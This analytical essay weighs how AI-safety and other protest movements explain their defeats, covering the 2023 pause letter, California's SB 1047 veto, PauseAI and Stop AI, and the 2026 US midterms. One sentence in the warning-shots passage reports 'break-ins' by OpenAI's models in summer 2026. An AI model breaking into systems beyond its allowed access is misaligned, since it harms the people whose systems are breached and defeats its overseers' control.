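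Moderate demands can appear to succeed more often because campaigns make them mostly to friendly governments. Suppose that 100 campaigns face a friendly government, which grants 60% of all demands, large or small, and another 100 face a hostile one, which grants 10%. If 80 of the campaigns facing the friendly government ask for rules and 20 ask for a halt, they win 48 sets of rules and 12 halts. If 20 of the campaigns facing the hostile government ask for rules and 80 ask for a halt, they win two sets of rules and eight halts. Half of the 100 requests for rules succeed, but only a fifth of the 100 requests for a halt do. A researcher who could not observe the governments' attitudes would conclude that moderate demands work two and a half times as well, although the choice of demand never affected the result.

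Campaigners who sense they are winning may also raise their demands, which would bias the results the other way by making strong demands look more effective than they are. California's SB 1047 and the smaller SB 53 seem to offer a cleaner comparison because the same senator wrote both. But the governor had an expert report to rely on by the second attempt, so the bills' scope was not the only difference between the two attempts.

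A campaign could avoid the problem by randomly assigning which request each legislator receives. ControlAI, for instance, could ask some legislators to support a treaty and others to support a reporting rule, then compare how many agreed. This would measure what legislators will sign, which is easier to change than how they will vote.

Counting wins also doesn't show how important each one is. A group that wins three of its ten demands may have changed more than a group that wins its only demand, but a researcher who scores each group against its own demands will rate the second group higher.

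### When a victory does not last

Some campaigns win what they ask for and still end up worse off. In 2015, students at Yale University and the University of Missouri protested against racism on campus. Both groups had long lists of demands, including the removal of people in charge, and won the main ones. At Yale, the heads of a residential college stepped down, and the university later renamed another college that had honoured a defender of slavery. At Missouri, the president and the campus chancellor resigned.

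Yale also created a widely accepted procedure for reconsidering the names of buildings. In Missouri, state legislators punished the university financially. Applications fell, especially from Black students, and the university ended up enrolling fewer Black students than before. Sociologists who compared the two campaigns concluded that a victory over the immediate target lasts only if other influential people come to accept it. They use "victory" for a concession from the target and "success" for a change in those other people's positions.

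The distinction is useful, but differences between the two universities could explain much of the result. Yale is private and very rich, while Missouri's legislators could cut their university's budget. The students' demands were similar in breadth and strength, so the comparison is not evidence for asking for less. It does suggest that AI campaigners should ask who could undo a concession. A law passed with only one party's votes could be undone after the next election, which is one reason to value conservative allies even if they insist on a weaker bill.

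Concessions can also fail because nobody carries them out. Pi and colleagues report that Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that had cut disabled people's care budgets, and that the state had still not finished replacing it in 2026.

Protest can continue after a victory. Piazza and Perretti (2020), in *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism*, found that antinuclear protest increased after American companies cancelled reactors, even though the threat had fallen. This is harder to reconcile with Meyer's view that people stop protesting once a government seems to have a problem under control. The outcomes may differ because a cancelled reactor is a complete local victory, while a government's promise to manage a risk mainly reassures people.

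A very strong demand can also fail and still influence policy. In 1934 the Townsend movement began campaigning for the US government to pay every American aged 60 or over $200 a month, funded by a sales tax. Congress never adopted the plan, but in 1935 it passed the Social Security Act, which created smaller pensions. Historians think the movement influenced that law. President Roosevelt's officials were already working on pensions, though, so it is difficult to say how much less generous the Act would have been without the demand for $200.

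## How do campaigns explain their defeats, and does the explanation matter?

A narrative of defeat is the story a movement tells about why it lost, and several researchers think it affects whether people try again. The Townsend movement never won the $200 monthly pension it demanded. Its supporters could say that Congress had ignored them, or that Congress had passed the Social Security Act partly to keep them quiet. The second explanation gives people a better reason to carry on, and many did for years after 1935.

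### Research on stories of defeat

Sociologists have written much more about how movements begin than about how they lose, though losing is common. Voss (1996), in *The collapse of a social movement*, points out that more than half of the groups Gamson studied failed at least in part.

In her article "Narratives of Defeat" (2015), the political scientist Karen Beckwith compared the stories that defeated movements tell. According to Wiklund's summary for Swedish activists, *Smart management of defeat*, Beckwith found that people who say "we were fooled" are likely never to try again, because being fooled is shameful. People are more likely to come back if they say that they gave their opponents a lot of trouble, or that they have learned something and will act differently next time.

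Wiklund applies this to Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power. The opponents lost and said that the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and others had deceived them. Wiklund thinks the resulting shame explains why Sweden has almost no anti-nuclear movement today. But the winning side had also promised to close all the reactors eventually, which gave people a reason to stop protesting whether or not they felt ashamed.

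Beckwith studied one comeback in *All is not lost* (2016). British miners lost their strike against pit closures in 1985. When the government announced in 1992 that it would close 31 more pits, women in the coalfields campaigned again, and Beckwith followed the communities around one of those pits, Parkside Colliery in north-west England. Protesters camped outside Parkside and a few women occupied it underground, but it closed in 1993. Activists can evidently return after a crushing defeat, though here it took a new threat to bring them back.

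The Knights of Labor, an American union open to most kinds of worker, had more than 700,000 members in 1886 but about 100,000 four years later, and it never recovered. Employers had organised against it and beaten it in a series of strikes. Kim Voss argued that the Knights also lacked "fortifying myths", stories that make a defeat understandable and let people see it as temporary. French unionists of the period, for example, could treat a lost strike as practice for a future general strike. The Knights had counted many employers as fellow producers, which made it harder to explain why employers had united to destroy them. Voss did not think a better story alone would have saved them, because the employers' associations did so much of the damage.

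Francesca Polletta, a sociologist who studied the stories of American civil-rights activists, has suggested that storytelling might help because people expect a story to contain setbacks before the end. A movement can therefore present a setback as an episode in a continuing struggle. A story can help without being cheerful. Musallam's *'Failure in the air'* describes Lebanese activists whose long-term projects had fallen apart. Telling each other about their past political experiences helped them go on seeing one another as activists.

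In all these cases, the story may result from the movement's condition rather than cause it. A movement that still has money, members and friendly politicians has good reason to tell a hopeful story, and it also has the means to recover.

The best evidence that an explanation of defeat can itself change what some people want next comes from elections. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned some Democratic voters to read that Hillary Clinton had lost in 2016 because her party focused on identity politics. Reading this did not affect white men's or Black women's preferences among candidates for the next election, but it had a substantial effect on white women's attitudes.

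Masket's *Learning from Loss* argues that stories about a lost election guide a party whether or not they are true, and that a party has more trouble choosing its next nominee when it cannot agree on why it lost. *Losers’ Conspiracy* (Miller, Farhart and Saunders, 2026) says that losers look for an explanation that protects their self-esteem as well as one that tells them what to do. Campaigners therefore have a motive to blame a rich opponent before they blame their own demand.

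The explanation of a defeat that best keeps people going may be useless for choosing the next demand. For example, the American activist Bill Moyer divided the life of a movement into eight stages. Engler and Engler, in *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, explain that a burst of protest and growth leads to a stage called "perception of failure". Knowing this might stop volunteers from giving up too early, but they could place any setback at that stage, even one that ends the movement.

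### What AI campaigners blame

Campaigners critical of AI have blamed their setbacks on six main causes, and opponents have added a seventh, that the demand was a mistake. For each explanation, the table lists the change that would follow and a result that would count against it.

| Explanation | What to do next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents had more money | Raise money and back candidates | Campaigns lose even when they outspend opponents |
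| The timing was wrong | Wait for a crisis with a bill ready | A crisis comes and no law follows |
| The public was not yet alarmed | Publicise the danger | Alarm rises and policy stays the same |
| The message was wrong | Talk about different harms | The new message draws no more support |
| There was too little organisation | Hire organisers and found local groups | Well-staffed campaigns do no better |
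| Allies asked for too little | Make a stronger demand | Stronger demands do worse with the same officials |
| The demand was a mistake | Drop it or redraw it | A government grants it and the predicted harm does not follow |

The explanations based on timing and public alarm are the hardest to disprove. If a crisis passes without a law, a campaigner can say it was too small, and if alarm has risen, that it has not risen enough. These explanations can be tested only if someone says in advance how large a crisis or how much alarm would be sufficient.

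AI campaigners can also use Beckwith's "we were fooled" explanation, because several companies promised to stop under certain conditions and then carried on. On her account, this explanation should discourage people, but the Center for AI Safety collected more than 1,000 signatures in a week for a statement against Anthropic that cited a dropped promise to pause. Many signatories had probably never relied on the promise, so they could feel angry without feeling foolish. The explanation may be more discouraging for people who took jobs at AI companies, or defended them, because they believed such promises.

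### The 2023 letter

No leading laboratory announced a pause after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Gemini Ultra, Google probably trained a larger model than GPT-4 that year. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian that September that many executives privately wanted to pause but felt trapped in a race, so no company could stop alone. The letter had already blamed a race, so its failure supported the institute's diagnosis and counted only against asking the companies first. If so, the next step was to ask governments to bind everyone. The institute has moved in that direction, although its 2025 statement did not name a government. Getting all the leading companies to agree to stop together would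 test the explanation, but nobody has done that yet.

Tegmark also thought the letter had succeeded in starting a public debate. Beckwith associates this kind of story with coming back after a defeat, but Tegmark's claim is hard to check. Governments began holding hearings and summits on AI within months of the letter. ChatGPT was also spreading very quickly at the time, and politicians might have acted just as soon without the letter.

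Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wrote in Time magazine that he had not signed the call for a six-month pause because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt enforced by governments. PauseAI and Stop AI have since asked for halts with no end date, and no government has granted one. Yudkowsky's complaint was mainly that a six-month pause would not have saved anyone even if every company had agreed to it, so the failure of these larger demands doesn't refute him. But his argument doesn't explain why the companies ignored the letter.

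Other critics thought the letter described the wrong danger. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied within days that it distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. They asked for transparency rules instead. The institute did not change course at the time, but it has since widened its message while still campaigning on superintelligence. The declaration it helped coordinate in 2026 covers labels on AI-generated content and liability for executives, and its advertising campaign is about protecting what is human.

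The explanation that the public was not yet alarmed fits poorly with the polling, at least in its simplest form. In April 2023, a YouGov poll found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause. Few of them can have cared enough to change a vote or join a march, so a campaigner could still argue that people agreed without being alarmed. That version is more plausible, but supporting it would take different evidence, such as how many people wrote to a legislator.

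Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, called the proposed moratorium "a terrible idea". He said that only governments could realistically stop every team from training larger models, and that it would be awful policy for them to halt technologies they did not understand. Tegmark and Ng therefore agreed that a voluntary pause would not work, but Tegmark concluded that governments should impose one, while Ng rejected the whole idea. The letter's failure cannot settle that disagreement, because both would have predicted it.

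### The veto of SB 1047

Supporters of California's SB 1047 often blamed the technology industry for Governor Newsom's veto in 2024. During the campaign, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, accused the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of spreading false claims about it, including that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. But so did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress, and the bill had powerful supporters too, including Elon Musk and a large group of Hollywood actors.

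If money was the problem, campaigners needed more of it, and they have since raised a great deal. In late 2025, two former members of Congress set up Public First, a network of super PACs, which are groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its main rival, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million.

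The two networks had their biggest fight in June 2026 over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, which counts against the idea that the side with more money wins. But the industry gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

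Over the whole election, campaigners who wanted stricter rules also spent more. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, while super PACs on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Campaigners can no longer assume that opponents will outspend them at elections. These figures do not show whether lobbying changed Newsom's mind in 2024.

Opponents said the bill deserved to fail. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and would harm open-source and academic research. After the veto, Newsom chose Li to help lead the expert group whose report the legislature later cited in SB 53. Whether or not Wiener believed he had asked for too much, he in effect acted on that explanation when he returned with SB 53.

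Newsom's signature on the smaller bill fits that explanation, but it also fits the view that the timing had been wrong, since a year had passed and a report now existed. Illinois provides slightly better evidence, because OpenAI supported the state's law despite its outside audits. Audits were therefore probably not what made SB 1047 unacceptable to the industry. The ban on unsafe releases is a likelier reason, since no state has enacted one.

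Polls taken at the time could not settle the matter. Those conducted for the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour, while a very differently worded poll for the state's chamber of commerce found more opposition than support. Most respondents had presumably never heard of the bill until the pollster described it.

### Two dozen people outside OpenAI

On 20 October 2026 about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco for the Freeze AI walkout. The simplest explanations for the low turnout are unrelated to AI. KQED reports that the walkout was on a Tuesday, when many people would have had to leave work or a class, and that the office was in the Bayview district, far from the city centre. Irreplaceable had also launched only in August, and its plan starts with building a mass base, so its leaders would expect early events to be small.

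Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI think existential AI safety has lacked an effective movement, an explanation that blames defeat on too little organisation. PauseAI has acted on this by hiring staff and founding national chapters. Its British marches grew from fewer than 50 people to several hundred within about two years, as one would expect if Da Rui and Fournes are right. But AI also became more capable and more frightening over the same period, which could also explain the growth. Irreplaceable could separate the two causes by randomly choosing which of its 50 locations get a paid organiser, then comparing turnout at the next walkout.

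The San Francisco rally was a small test of the advice not to open with extinction. Its signs were about big technology companies and water, and hardly anyone came. A month later, PauseAI UK put extinction in the name of its London march and drew at least several hundred people. The comparison is far from fair, because the London march was on a Saturday and brought supporters together in one place, while the walkout spread them over 50 places. Still, a campaign that leads with everyday harms can also have a poor turnout.

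PauseAI also says that the human mind makes extinction from AI hard to believe and hard to act on. This may be true, but it can excuse almost any turnout. A campaign can blame a low turnout on the danger being too abstract, and a high one wouldn't count against the explanation, because the people who came could be said to have overcome the difficulty.

Many campaigners have expected a frightening AI accident to make governments act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for years, disagreed in 2022. He pointed out that governments had done little to restrict dangerous virus research even after the COVID-19 pandemic, and he doubted that they would respond any more sensibly to an AI accident.

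The break-ins by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 were a partial test of whether warning shots lead to change. Within weeks, politicians had proposed new laws and chief executives had begun asking for limits. But by early December Congress had passed neither the superintelligence ban nor the milder Stop Rogue AI Act, and a September protest in San Francisco had been as small as the October walkout there. The accidents changed what politicians and executives were willing to propose much faster than they changed the law or increased turnout at protests. Someone who believes in warning shots can answer that nobody died, and that a worse accident would have a larger effect.

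Polls make it hard to believe that few people want a freeze, though opponents could cite small crowds as evidence. Transformer summarised one poll, published with its series on the 2028 election, under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". Turnout measures how many people will give up an afternoon for a cause, and most people who hold an opinion never do.

### The violence scare at Stop AI

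In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a former member of Stop AI, WIRED reported. Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that his statements renouncing nonviolence had made the member fear he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. The group expelled the founder and warned the police and the companies. The feared attack did not happen.

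Stop AI presented this as one man's betrayal of its values. That explanation implied that the group should remove him and carry on, and it kept both its demand and its commitment to nonviolent protest. A year later, in November 2026, its members joined the treaty march in San Francisco. The explanation may be correct, but a group could give it after almost any violent incident by expelling the person responsible and saying he never represented it.

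Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, knew some of the group's members. Torres told The Atlantic that people who believe everyone is about to die can sincerely commit to nonviolence, but that the belief also inclines them to think any measure might be justified. If Torres is right, expelling one person is not enough, and groups would also need to look after members who are losing hope and say often, and in detail, which methods they reject.

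An opponent can extend this argument to say that campaigners should stop talking about extinction. The alleged firebombing of Sam Altman's home five months later seems to support that, because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. But hardly any of the very large number of people who have heard the warnings have attacked anyone. Two alleged cases are too few to show whether groups that talk about extinction produce more violence than groups that talk about jobs or water. And if the warnings are true, some risk of violence would not be a good enough reason to keep quiet.

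PauseAI had less to explain because it had refused to let the future founders of Stop AI break the law in its name. Its leaders could treat the scare as confirmation of its rule against breaking the law, though the scare supports that rule less than it appears to, because Stop AI's other members also broke the law at OpenAI's doors and did not threaten anyone.

### Who won the 2026 midterms?

Campaigns explain victories in the same self-serving ways, and everyone had results to explain after the American elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and local voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

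Several people read the 2026 midterms as a vote about AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to provide them. She had already co-written a federal AI bill, so this reading suits her. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped shape important races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

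Others explain the result without AI. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) attributes it to high living costs, opposition to the war in Iran and doubts about President Trump's deportations. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says AI does not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, call much the same conclusion an "uncontroversial early verdict".

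Brian Merchant, a writer and strong critic of the AI industry, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, disagreed about how to read a single exit poll. Kovacevich pointed out that AI and data centres came last of the five issues in the poll, and was unimpressed by a figure of 23%. In *A generative election* (2026), Merchant replies that 23% is high, and that voters understand how inequality, data centres and billionaires' election spending are connected. He adds that more than half of voters called data centre issues important to their vote. Gage puts the share who called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor at 56%.

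Both men can be right about the numbers. The 23% is probably the share who chose "crucial", and AI can rank last of five issues and still matter to most voters. But neither figure shows that AI changed anybody's vote. A loyal Democrat might have called all five issues crucial and voted the same way as in 2024. Merchant accepts that AI was almost certainly not what most voters were talking about on election day. Showing whether concern about AI moved voters from one party to the other would require a survey that followed the same people over time.

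The campaign groups' record has a similar weakness. According to Gage, two populist groups opposed a total of 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI spending fight lost. A group could therefore have built a perfect record just by opposing vulnerable Republicans.

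The industry's groups could also claim a good record on paper. Super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries were undefeated in safe races (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). The day after the vote, White counted 12 competitive races with a result, and the groups' side had lost nine of them (*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026). The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers in those races and $28.3 million on the winners. Leaving out safe seats is a fair way to judge whether the money made a difference, and campaigners should apply the same test to their own victories. Even within the industry, Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

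The South Carolina Senate race shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of AI on an election. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won a seat that few people expected a Democrat to win. But Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas that night, so Andrews might have won without the nickname.

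A race between two Democrats is more informative because the national swing cannot explain the result. In Los Angeles, Angela Gonzales Torres challenged the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez from the left, attacked him for accepting help from an AI super PAC, and defeated him. Her win is better evidence that the industry's money can hurt a candidate, but Gomez had nearly lost to another challenger from the left in 2022, before any AI super PAC existed.

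The ballot measures are the best evidence of what voters wanted, because people voted directly on data centres rather than on a candidate with views on many issues. But they show support only for the narrowest demand, such as banning data centres from Edgewater, Florida, and not for safety tests or a treaty. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 probably overstates how well they would do in the rest of the country.

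This argument matters less to what campaigners should ask for next than they might think. The new Democratic majority is equally large whether voters chose it because of AI or because of prices and the war, though a vote about AI would give it a mandate for strong rules and its members more to fear from voters if they let AI legislation drop. Hashim accepts that AI decided few votes but thinks the election may still have decided the future of AI. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027, so his explanation, unlike most of those above, can be checked by a set date. He expects the bill to be stronger than the one Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Trump would have to sign it, which Hashim considers more likely than before but not certain.
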